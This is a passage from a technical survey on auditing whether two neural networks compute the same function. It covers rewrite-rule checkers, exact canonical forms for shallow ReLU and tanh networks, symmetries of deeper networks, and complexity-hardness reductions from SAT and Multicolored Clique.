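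For whole models, researchers use rewrite rules on a graph in which each node is an operation on an entire array. The difficulty of the check depends on the number of operations rather than the number of weights. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) compares a model that runs on one device with a version that spreads the work over several. Suppose two devices split the matrix product XW. One multiplies the left half of X by the top half of W, the other multiplies the remaining halves, and the program adds the results. A rewrite rule equates this sum with XW. The checker puts both graphs into one structure called an e-graph and applies rules repeatedly to merge expressions that must be equal into groups. If the two outputs end up in the same group, the versions are equal.

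Such a checker needs a rule for every trick the programmers used. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, which reduces this burden by finding and validating rewrite rules during the check.

A rule-based proof is certain if the rules are correct, but failing to find one doesn't show that the networks differ, because a rule may be missing. The random test needs no list of rules and never rejects an equal pair, but a pair it accepts is only probably equal. Recent superoptimizers have tended to use rules. *Prism* (2026) represents a large family of programs as one graph with symbolic parameters and checks equivalence from axioms. Its programs run up to 2.2 times as fast as those of earlier superoptimizers. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes a superoptimizer for Ascend processors that supports both methods but uses rules by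 default. Its random test runs on the host processor, which is too slow for the many candidates in a search.

### Rounding and changed weights

All these methods treat numbers as exact, but deployed programs round them. In half precision, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, the ordinary softmax fails for the scores 12 and 11. Since e¹² is about 162,755, the computer stores it as infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number". The version that subtracts the maximum score before exponentiating gives the first score its correct weight, 0.73. The two programs still pass every check in this section because they are equal over the reals.

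Driscoll and colleagues chose exact real arithmetic because fast kernels almost always add numbers in a different order from the reference program, so a checker that required identical rounding would reject many of them. Exact arithmetic also separates reordering from mistakes. For example, a kernel that omits a clipping step, which limits how large a value can become, computes a different function but may stay within the tolerance of an ordinary numerical test. An auditor needs a separate analysis of the deployed number format to bound the effect of rounding.

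These checks also can't detect a change of weights when they treat the weights as variables, so the auditor has to compare the hash of the deployed weight file with that of the audited one. If the compiler changes how the weights are stored, the conversion needs its own check. If the weights were quantized or retrained, proving the program correct does not bound how far its outputs are from those of the audited model.

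## Comparing shallow networks by reducing them to a standard form

Random test points work for polynomial networks but not for ReLU networks, because a ReLU network can be zero almost everywhere without being the zero function. Take a network with n inputs and a single hidden unit,

ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − ½)),

on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1. The output is positive only if the inputs add up to more than n − ½, which happens only near the corner where all of them are 1. If yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ is the distance of input i from 1, the condition becomes y₁ + … + yₙ < ½. For n = 2 this region is a triangle of area 1/8, and in general its volume is (½)ⁿ/n!. For n = 20 that is about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. An auditor who tested a billion random points per second for a year would have about a one in 80 million chance of hitting the region, and a large outgoing weight can make the output there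 as big as a developer likes.

The weights make it easy to see that the network does not compute the zero function. The unit's function bends along the hyperplane x₁ + … + xₙ = n − ½, and no other unit in the network can cancel the bend. (A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line in the plane.) For networks with one hidden layer, this observation leads to an exact white-box check that runs in polynomial time.

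### Checking whether the bends cancel

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

f(x) = B + a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where wᵢ is the vector of incoming weights of unit i, bᵢ is its bias and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. To compare two such networks on all real inputs:

1. Form the difference network. It has the hidden units of both networks, with the outgoing weights of the second one negated.
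2. Replace each unit whose incoming weights are all zero by the constant it contributes.
3. Divide each remaining unit's incoming weights and bias by its first nonzero incoming weight, and record that divisor as c. Two units bend along the same hyperplane exactly when this gives the same list of numbers. Put such units into one group.
4. For each group, add up a·|c| over its units. This sum is the group's total bend. If any total is nonzero, the networks differ.
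5. If every total is zero, the difference is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Run both networks on n + 1 affinely independent points (points that do not all lie in one hyperplane), such as the origin and the n points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the others 0. The networks are equal exactly when they agree on all of these.

For several outputs, repeat steps 4 and 5 for each. The grouping stays the same.

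Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that steps 2 to 4 are correct. They showed that it is possible to decide in polynomial time whether a single network with one hidden layer has more than one linear piece. Applying this result to the difference network leaves only the affine remainder to compare.

The proof handles one group at a time. Let g be the affine function that the units of a group share after the division in step 3, so that each unit computes ReLU(c·g) for some constant c. If c is positive, this equals c·ReLU(g). If c is negative, it equals |c|·ReLU(−g), which is |c|·(ReLU(g) − g). The group therefore contributes its total bend times ReLU(g), plus an affine function. If every group's total bend is zero, only an affine function remains.

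Suppose instead that one group has a nonzero total. The other hyperplanes meet this group's hyperplane only in lower-dimensional sets, so we can choose a point p on it that lies on none of the others. Near p every other group is affine and cannot remove the bend, so the difference is not the zero function. To find an input that proves this, we move a short distance from p in the directions w and −w. An affine function's value at p is the average of its values at these two new points. The bend makes this false for the difference network, so its output is nonzero at one or more of the three points. The auditor can run both networks there and confirm the rejection without relying on the algebra. Stargalla and colleagues note that Froese and colleagues had already given a test of this kind for networks without biases.

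For two networks with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units each, the check sorts 2,000 lists of 1,001 numbers and runs each network 1,001 times. It does not enumerate the linear pieces, which would be impractical because even 100 hidden units on 20 inputs can produce about 7 × 10²⁰ of them. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

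Deployed models have more than one hidden layer, but the feed-forward block of a transformer has only one. When that block uses ReLU, the check can handle it as part of a piece-by-piece comparison.

### A pair with no unit in common

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with two inputs and three hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

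g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Each unit of g has the same hyperplane as a unit of f but is active on the opposite side, so reordering and positive rescaling cannot turn one network into the other. The difference network has six units in three groups. In the group for the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 2, the unit from f has a = 1 and c = 1, and the unit from g has a = −1 and c = −1. The total bend is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, and the other two groups cancel in the same way, so the difference is affine. Both networks output −6 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they are equal everywhere.

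Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, negating a unit's input weights and bias subtracts an affine term from the function. Here the three subtracted terms, x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, add up to −4, so changing the output bias from −6 to −10 keeps the function the same.

Small changes to g show how each step can reject. If the output bias is changed to −9, all the bends still cancel, but g outputs −5 at the origin, where f outputs −6. If instead the unit ReLU(x₁ + 1) gets the outgoing weight 1.5, the total bend along x₁ = −1 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The point (−1, 0) lies on that hyperplane and on neither of the others. One unit to one side, at (−2, 0), both networks output −5. One unit to the other side, at (0, 0), f outputs −6 and the altered g outputs −5.5.

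### A standard form for one hidden layer

Instead of forming a difference network for every pair, an auditor can reduce each network separately. Using the same grouping, write the function as a sum of total bend times ReLU(g), one term for each group with a nonzero total, plus one affine function. Both networks above reduce to

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − x₁ − x₂ − 8.

The two networks for the larger of two numbers both reduce to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. By the argument about bends, two networks that compute the same function have the same reduced description, so that description is a standard form. An auditor can compute it once for the audited network, sort the terms, store a hash and compare it with the hashes of later releases.

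Ramakrishnan reduces networks to a different standard form, called the minimal form. The reduction deletes units that contribute nothing, merges units that are positive multiples of each other, scales the outgoing weights to 1 or −1 and sorts the units. Two networks with the same minimal form are equal, but f and g above have different minimal forms because this reduction never turns a unit around. Ramakrishnan proves that turning units around is the only way equal networks can still differ after the reduction, and that the affine amounts from the turned units must add up to a constant. For almost all weights, no set of units satisfies this condition, so the only equal networks of the same shape are reorderings and rescalings.

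Finding out whether a given network has such a partner can be hard. With one input, it requires finding a subset of numbers that adds up to zero, a version of the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Comparing two given networks needs no search, because the second network already shows which units have been turned.

The check also works on a box, where each input has a lower and an upper limit. The auditor takes the n + 1 test points from inside the box and ignores the group of any hyperplane that does not pass through the inside, since it causes no bend there. The auditor can check whether a hyperplane passes through by computing the smallest and largest values of w·x + b on the box, setting each input to one of its limits according to the sign of its weight.

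### Tanh units

The activation tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. It has no bends, but a theorem that Héctor Sussmann published in 1992 leads to a similar check. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states it for networks with one input,

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ·tanh(bₕx + cₕ),

and notes that it extends to several inputs and outputs. A network is reducible if it meets any of these conditions:

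- some outgoing weight aᵢ is zero;
- some incoming weight bᵢ is zero;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two units have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases.

Sussmann proved that a network is reducible exactly when a smaller network computes the same function. He also proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by reordering units and flipping signs. Flipping a unit's signs means negating its aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together, which leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

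An argument with complex numbers shows why nothing else is possible. The function tanh(z) becomes infinite when z is an odd multiple of iπ/2. A unit tanh(bx + c) with b > 0 becomes infinite at complex inputs x with real part −c/b, and the nearest of these are at distance π/(2b) from the real line. Two networks that agree on the real line also agree at complex inputs, so all these infinities must cancel in their difference. We can flip signs in the difference so that every b is positive, then merge identical units. Among the remaining units that share one value of −c/b, the one with the largest b becomes infinite closest to the real line. No other unit can cancel that infinity, so its outgoing weight must be zero. Removing this unit and repeating the argument shows that every outgoing weight in the difference is zero.

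Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives a reduction whose running time grows like h log h for h hidden units. With a final sort, it becomes an equivalence test:

1. Remove each unit with zero incoming weight and add its constant a·tanh(c) to the output bias.
2. Flip signs so that every incoming weight is positive. With several inputs, make the first nonzero one positive.
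3. Merge units with the same incoming weights and bias by adding their outgoing weights.
4. Delete units whose outgoing weight is now zero, and sort the rest.

Two networks are equal exactly when the results are identical. For example, take

f(x) = 2·tanh(x + 1) − 3·tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(−2x)

g(x) = 5·tanh(x + 1) + 4·tanh(3x) + 4·tanh(−3x) − tanh(2x).

In f, flipping the second unit gives 3·tanh(x + 1), which merges with the first. In g, the two middle units cancel. Both networks reduce to −tanh(2x) + 5·tanh(x + 1).

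A computer cannot store a number like tanh(1) exactly, so an exact test should leave the constants from step 1 unevaluated and merge two of them only when their biases are equal or opposite. This misses no cancellations if the weights are rational, because values of tanh at different positive rational numbers cannot cancel one another or a rational output bias.

If two tanh networks agree on an interval, they agree everywhere, as polynomials do, so the domain matters less than it does for ReLU networks. Comparing their outputs numerically is still a poor substitute for comparing their weights, because rounding can hide differences. For example, tanh(x + 20) differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁷ for every x ≥ 0, so double precision rounds it to exactly 1.

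Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved a similar uniqueness theorem for deeper tanh networks under certain conditions. Within a layer, the biases must be nonzero and differ in absolute value, and no weight may be zero. The ratio of two weights leading from the same unit to different units in the next layer must not be a fraction with a denominator up to 100D², where D is the width of the layer. Almost all real weights and biases meet these conditions. But if the weights are 8-bit integers, every such ratio has a denominator of at most 128, so the theorem does not cover them.

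### Two hidden layers of ReLU units

For tanh, the sign flip is the only source of redundancy at any depth, according to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026). Deep ReLU networks also have symmetries that involve several layers at once and that no sequence of changes to single layers can produce. Here are three networks with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

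p = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

q = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂) − 0.5)

r = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

All three compute the same function. At (4, 1) each outputs 2, and at (4, −2) each outputs 3. In p, the first unit bends at x₁ = 0, but the outer unit is off until x₁ exceeds 1, so the bend doesn't affect the output. We can therefore move the bend to 0.5, as in q, and correct the outer bias. The network r reverses the direction of the second unit and changes the first to compensate.

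These are examples of the symmetries that Gegenfurtner and colleagues described in May 2026 for networks with two hidden layers (they call these three-layer networks, counting the output layer). The second layer hides a first-layer hyperplane if every second-layer unit has a positive weight from that hyperplane's unit, no positive weight from any other first-layer unit and no positive bias. The hidden hyperplane can then slide, within limits, without changing the output. If the second layer has only one unit, as in p, the other first-layer units can also be turned around, in any combination.

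Second-layer units whose weights and biases are all positive create another kind of symmetry. Their inputs are outputs of ReLU units and so are never negative, which means these units are always active and act as affine functions of their inputs. Several of them can be mixed together, and sometimes they can absorb the affine term left over when another unit's weights and bias change sign.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that these symmetries, together with reordering, rescaling and dead units (units that are never active), are the only ones when two conditions hold. The first hidden layer must be no wider than the input, which they call a bottleneck, and the weights must be "generic". The second hidden layer can have any width.

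The polynomial-time equivalence test starts by checking the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. It uses them to find and remove dead units and to determine whether the layer hides a hyperplane.

If the second layer hides none of the first layer's bends, the first layers of the two networks must be the same except for the order of their neurons and positive scaling. In a generic bottleneck, the outputs of the first layer take every combination of nonnegative values. The rest of each network is a one-hidden-layer network on these values, so the test compares hyperplanes, bends and one affine piece, much as it does for networks with one hidden layer.

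If the second layer hides a hyperplane, all the other first-layer hyperplanes must match. The test then solves for a single number t, the distance the hidden hyperplane has moved. From p to q, for example, the inner bias changes by t = −0.5 and the outer bias by +0.5. If the second layer has only one unit, the test first determines which of the other units face the opposite way, so it doesn't have to try all combinations.

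Random weights rarely have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling hidden units. For networks with 20 units in each hidden layer, a bound by Gegenfurtner and colleagues implies that fewer than one in 50,000 weight settings, measured by volume, have such extra symmetries.

The method cannot be extended to deeper networks by checking two layers at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers has only the standard symmetries, but the whole network has more. The second layer's outputs are bounded, and the third layer's biases are large enough to keep its units always active.

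*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* gives a complete set of symmetries for deep ReLU networks, meaning that some sequence of these symmetries connects any two networks that compute the same function. This does not provide a fast test, because nobody knows how to find the sequence efficiently, and if a short one always existed, NP would equal coNP.

### What "generic" leaves out

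Weights are generic if they meet two conditions. First, the sets where units bend must be in general position, so no two coincide and, in the plane, no three meet at a point. Second, whichever units are switched off, the product of the remaining weight matrices must have the highest rank its size allows.

Together these conditions rule out duplicate units in the first layer, pairs such as ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and zero weights between the two hidden layers. Pruning sets weights to zero, so a network with any pruned connection between its hidden layers is not generic. Storing weights in a few bits also makes such coincidences common.

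The non-generic settings have zero volume, so a random draw of real numbers would never produce one. But developers don't draw weights at random, and anyone who wants to defeat the test can choose non-generic ones on purpose. Without either condition the problem is coNP-hard, so there are pairs of networks that no known efficient method can settle. Confirming that a network is generic is also difficult. Checking the definition directly for two hidden layers of 20 units means examining about 2⁴⁰ selections of units. Adding a little noise would make the weights generic, but it would also change the functions the auditor is trying to compare.

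An acceptance remains valid for non-generic networks, because it rests on weight changes that preserve the function whether or not the weights are generic. A rejection may be wrong for such networks, and an adversary can exploit this. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a network, and the developer releases it again with some units split into duplicates and others turned around. The test may report that the two networks differ although they compute the same function. Removing duplicates first would undo the simplest disguises, but not all of them. An auditor should therefore treat a rejection as final only after finding an input on which the outputs differ.

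### Rounded weights and hyperplanes that nearly coincide

Exact grouping requires exactly proportional weights, and rounding breaks the proportionality. Multiplying the weight 0.1 and the bias 0.7 by 3 in double precision gives 0.30000000000000004 and 2.0999999999999996. The networks 3·ReLU(0.1x + 0.7) and ReLU(0.30000000000000004x + 2.0999999999999996) were meant to be equal, but they bend at points near −7 that are about 10⁻¹⁵ apart. In exact arithmetic, the check finds two groups with nonzero bends and rejects the pair. This is correct for the stored weights, but the outputs differ by at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for x between −10 and 10.

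Running the check in floating point adds rounding errors. Ramakrishnan's published program for the minimal form takes square roots and tests whether the results are exactly zero, so a sum that should cancel can come out slightly nonzero and leave a spurious unit. Since floating-point weights are fractions, an auditor can avoid this by dividing as in step 3, instead of taking square roots, and computing with exact fractions.

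Grouping hyperplanes that nearly coincide can compensate for rounded weights, but the groups may depend on the order in which the hidden units are processed. Suppose three units have the same incoming weight and biases 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the tolerance is 1. In the greedy method that Farrugia-Roberts gives for tanh networks, each unit joins a group if it lies within the tolerance of the unit that started it, and otherwise starts a new one. Beginning with 0 produces two groups and beginning with 0.8 produces one, even though the order of the units has no effect on the function. Finding the best grouping instead is computationally hard. Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each weight by at most a given tolerance can make a tanh network reducible to a given number of units.

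Merging can also hide a large difference. The three-unit bump from the beginning has bends K/δ, −2K/δ and K/δ at points spaced δ apart. If the tolerance is larger than 2δ, the distance between the outer two points, all three units fall into one group and their bends add up to zero. The check then accepts a pair of networks whose outputs differ by K in the middle of the bump. A developer who knows the tolerance can choose δ small enough to make this happen.

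To guard against this, the auditor can bound how much each merge can change the output. ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so replacing one unit with a slightly different one changes the output by at most the absolute value of its outgoing weight times the largest change in w·x + b on the domain. The sum of these bounds over all merges bounds the total error. For the rounded pair above, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Moving the outer two bends of the bump to the middle one gives a bound of 2K, so the auditor can see that this merge is not safe.

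## Why the check is intractable for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers

Networks with one hidden layer are easy to compare because each unit's bend runs along a whole hyperplane. A second-layer unit, however, can output zero everywhere except in a small region. It then hides the first layer's bends outside that region, and finding the region can be NP-hard.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, and is coNP-complete for every fixed number of hidden layers from two on. Proving coNP-completeness requires showing that every unequal pair has a short proof of inequality, which puts the problem in coNP, and that every problem in coNP can be translated into a comparison of two such networks.

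### A short proof that two networks differ

The proof of inequality is a list with one bit for each hidden unit of the difference network, stating whether the unit is active. An auditor who receives such a list can check it in polynomial time:

1. Replace the weights and biases of all inactive units with zeros and multiply the layers together. The result is an affine function c·x + b, which the difference network computes wherever the list is correct.
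2. Compute the input of each hidden unit in the same way. It must be positive if the unit is active and at most zero if it is not. These inequalities describe the activation region.
3. Use linear programming to confirm that the region is full-dimensional, meaning that it contains a small ball.
4. Confirm that c and b are not both zero.

A nonzero affine function cannot be zero on a whole ball, so the two networks differ somewhere in the region. Conversely, if two networks differ at one input, they differ throughout a small ball around it, because their outputs are continuous. Finitely many activation regions cover that ball, so at least one of them is full-dimensional and the difference between the networks' outputs on it is a nonzero affine function. Every unequal pair therefore has such a list.

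An auditor who skips step 3 can accept a false proof. The network

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

is zero everywhere, since the first three terms add up to x and the last two to −x. At x = 0 only the first unit is active, and the affine function for that list is x, which is not the zero function. But the region consists of the single point 0, where x is zero.

Stargalla and colleagues bound the bit length of every coefficient in this check by a polynomial in the size of the network. For example, if the difference network has two hidden layers of 20 units, at most 20 inputs, and weights that are fractions with 8-bit numerators and denominators, no coefficient needs more than 42,336 bits.

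### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment to its variables makes a Boolean formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". SAT is NP-complete, so deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.

Take the formula

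(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, only x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 satisfies it. Each clause becomes a ReLU unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Let P be the sum of these penalties. On binary inputs, ReLU(⅓ − P) is ⅓ for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other. This would be enough if the network accepted only binary inputs.

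This construction can fail when the inputs are real numbers rather than just 0 or 1. Adding the clause (x₁ or not x₂), with the penalty ReLU(x₂ − x₁), makes the formula unsatisfiable. But at the point (½, ½), all four penalties are zero and the network outputs ⅓, so it does not compute the zero function.

Stargalla and colleagues solve this by also penalizing inputs that are not binary. The function

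D(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(2x − 2)

is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The corrected network is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(⅓ − D(x₁) − D(x₂) − P).

For the unsatisfiable formula with four clauses, we can prove by hand that f is zero everywhere. Write u₁ and u₂ for the distances of x₁ and x₂ from ½. The four penalties add up to |x₁ + x₂ − 1| + |x₁ − x₂|, which is twice the larger of u₁ and u₂. Also, D(x₁) is at least ½ − u₁, and D(x₂) is at least ½ − u₂. The input of the outer ReLU is therefore at most

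⅓ − 1 + u₁ + u₂ − 2·max(u₁, u₂) ≤ −⅔,

so the outer unit is never active.

For the satisfiable formula with three clauses, f(0, 1) = ⅓, and the output is positive only inside a hexagon of area 1/12 around that point. One way to prove that the networks differ is to list 6 of the 12 hidden units as active. This pattern occurs in the triangle where x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 and x₁ + x₂ < 7/6. The output there is 7/3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂, which is about 0.133 at (0.05, 1.05).

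The same construction works for n variables if we replace ⅓ with δ = 1/(n + 1). A corner is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

- At a corner that satisfies the formula, all distances and penalties are zero, so the output is δ.
- Suppose a corner makes some clause false, and every input is within δ of that corner. The clause has at most n literals (variables or negated variables), and each has changed by at most δ. The penalty is then at least 1 − nδ = δ, so the output is 0.
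- At all other points that are not close to a corner, some input is at least δ away from both 0 and 1, so the output is again 0.

The network is therefore zero everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For n variables and m clauses, it has 4n + m units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs only 831 hidden units. Every weight is 0, ±1 or ±2, so limiting the weights to a few bits doesn't make the problem easy. The problem is also hard for deeper networks, because extra hidden layers can pass the output on unchanged. It stays hard when inputs are restricted to between 0 and 1, because that domain contains all the corners.

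The check is also hard when the auditor knows one of the networks well. Adding f to the output of any reference network g gives a network that computes g if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this step to show that recognizing networks that compute a given function is hard for every family of functions that small ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers can compute.

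These results concern the worst case, and exact solvers settle many pairs. But a developer can choose the formula, for example one stating that some bits form a password with a given cryptographic hash. The developer knows the password and so knows an input where the two networks differ, while an auditor would have to break the hash function to find one.

### Equal pairs without a short proof

If every equal pair had a short proof of equality that an auditor could check in polynomial time, a coNP-complete problem would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some equal pairs have no short proof, so no developer, solver or far more capable AI system could supply one, however much computing power it used.

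If NP ≠ coNP, then for any proof format that an auditor can check in polynomial time and any polynomial limit on proof length, some pairs of networks that compute the same function have no proof in that format within the limit. A particular pair may still have a short proof in another format, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular pair is impossible to certify.

If a developer produced the deployed network by reordering, rescaling and merging units of the audited one, a log of these steps is a short proof that the two networks compute the same function. A developer who trains a second network from scratch has no such log, even if the two networks happen to compute the same function.

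The limit also applies only to written proofs. Complexity theorists showed in 1990 that a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a verifier of any true coNP statement by answering random questions, with a small probability of error. The known methods require the prover to solve counting problems at least as hard as the original check, so they are not a practical way to certify large networks.

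### Why the algebraic methods fail

A ReLU network is a circuit of additions, multiplications by constants, and maxima. ReLU(z) is the maximum of 0 and z, and conversely, the three-unit network from Bollig's notes computes the maximum of any two numbers. A ReLU network differs from an arithmetic circuit in that it takes maxima instead of multiplying variable quantities together.

This replacement invalidates the argument behind random testing, because the output no longer has a degree that limits how often it can be zero. For example, the network for a 20-variable formula with a single satisfying assignment is nonzero only on a region of volume less than 2 × 10⁻³⁹.

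The size of a fixed list of test points would have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, n. For each corner of the n-dimensional cube, there is a formula that only this corner satisfies, made of n clauses with one literal each, such as "x₁ and not x₂ and x₃" for n = 3. The corresponding network is nonzero only within δ of its corner, and for n ≥ 2 these neighbourhoods don't overlap. A list that distinguishes all these networks from the zero network must therefore contain at least 2ⁿ points. For 100 inputs that is about 10³⁰ points, although each network has only 501 hidden units. Choosing later points in response to earlier outputs doesn't help, because every output is 0 until a test point falls within δ of the network's corner.

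This bound on black-box testing requires no unproved assumption. A white-box check can decide equivalence immediately for these particular networks by reading the clauses from the weights. But in general it must determine whether the outer unit is ever active, which is the same problem as SAT for networks built from formulas.

### Few inputs

If the networks have few inputs and few layers, an auditor can list all the activation regions with a procedure that Froese and colleagues describe in detail. The hyperplanes of the first hidden layer cut the input space into pieces, and the first layer is affine on each piece. Within each piece, the units of the second layer have their own hyperplanes, which cut it further. After the last hidden layer, the difference network is affine on each remaining region, and the two networks compute the same function exactly when all these affine functions are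 zero.

If no layer has more than n units, there are d inputs and L hidden layers, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^(Ld). This is polynomial in n when d and L are fixed. For a difference network with two hidden layers of 40 units, the maximum number of regions is about

- 670,000 for 2 inputs,
- 5.8 × 10¹¹ for 5 inputs,
- 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for 10 inputs.

Alternatively, an auditor can try every possible list of active units. This works for any number of inputs, but 40 hidden units in total already give about 10¹² lists.

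The weakness of the region method is its exponent Ld, which grows with the number of inputs d. For large networks with few inputs, an algorithm with running time f(d)·N^c would be much better, where N is the size of the networks, f is any function and c is a constant independent of d. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). Hardness for one of the classes W[1], W[2] and so on is evidence that a problem has no such algorithm. In particular, a W[1]-hard problem has none unless FPT = W[1], which most theorists doubt.

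Froese and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness by a reduction from Multicolored Clique. In this problem, each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input for each colour, and its value selects a node of that colour.

For example, take two red nodes numbered 1 and 2, a green node numbered 4 and a blue node numbered 8. The numbers are chosen so that every pair has a different sum. Edges connect 1 with 4, 2 with 8, and 4 with 8. The network adds up two kinds of spikes, each of height 1 and made from three ReLU units:

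- one spike for each node, where the input for its colour equals the node's number;
- one spike for each edge, where the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of the two nodes' numbers.

At (1, 4, 8), all three inputs select nodes, which gives 3. The sums 1 + 4 = 5 and 4 + 8 = 12 belong to edges, which adds 2, but 1 + 8 = 9 does not, so the total is 5. Adding an edge between 1 and 8 would raise the total to 6. The spikes are narrow enough that no other real input can exceed 5 unless the graph has a triangle with one node of each colour.

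Call this total S. A network with one hidden layer computes S, and the graph has such a triangle exactly when S can exceed 5. Adding one more ReLU as a second hidden layer gives a network that computes ReLU(S − 5), which is equivalent to the zero network exactly when the graph has no such triangle. The number of inputs equals the number of colours, however many nodes the graph has, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for equivalence would also solve Multicolored Clique. With L ≥ 2 hidden layers, deciding that two networks differ is W[L − 1]-hard.

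The example also shows that ε-equivalence is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, for which exact equivalence is easy. Since S is never negative, it stays within 2.5 of the constant 2.5 exactly when it never exceeds 5.

### One input and narrow layers

Having few inputs makes the check easier only if the number of hidden layers is also limited. A single real number can encode an assignment in its digits, and successive layers can extract the digits one at a time. Froese and colleagues use this idea to prove that equivalence is coNP-hard for networks with one input and no limit on the number of layers. Their networks have wide layers, because the number of units that extract a digit grows with the number of variables.

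*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that four units in each layer are enough. The construction writes an assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For the formula

(y₁ or not y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂),

the assignment "y₁ true, y₂ false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. With the digits 1 and 3, numbers starting with 1 lie between ¼ and ½ and those starting with 3 lie above ¾, so the network has room to change its reading gradually in between.

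To read the next digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the first digit, giving 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4. It then puts that digit at the end, giving 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. After one such step for each variable, the number is back at 7/16 and the network has evaluated one clause. A second number records which clauses were false. For 7/16, the final output is 3/4 because the second clause is false. For 5/16, which encodes "both true", the final output is 0.

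The main theorem in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* is that reachability is NP-complete for networks of width 4. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether some input between 0 and 1 produces a given output, such as 0. A companion result is that deciding equivalence with the zero network is coNP-complete. For inputs that encode assignments, width 3 is enough. With m clauses, the output is 0 if the assignment satisfies the formula and at least 3/4ᵐ otherwise. Therefore ReLU(3/4ᵐ − output) is zero on every encoded input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

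To extend the result to all real inputs between 0 and 1, the network has to detect numbers that are not close to any encoding. It applies a small two-unit circuit n times, and the result is zero only near the 2ⁿ valid encodings, which are arranged like the early stages of a Cantor set. Carrying this result to the end of the network takes one more unit in each layer, which raises the width from 3 to 4.

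Such networks are far deeper than ordinary ones. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses requires 43,000 digit-reading steps in sequence, each with several layers. Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time method that relies only on the layers being narrow, but it doesn't show that a narrow network with ten layers is hard to check.

The table separates equivalence from reachability, which here includes asking whether the output can exceed a given bound.

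| ReLU networks | Reachability | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Fixed number of hidden layers, at least two | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Fixed numbers of inputs and hidden layers | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| One input, any number of layers | NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| One input in [0, 1], width 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
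| One input in [0, 1], width 2 or 3 | open | open |
| One input in [0, 1], width 4 | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Equivalence is easy to check for networks of width 1 because each computes a monotonic function with few linear pieces, so an auditor can list the pieces and compare them.

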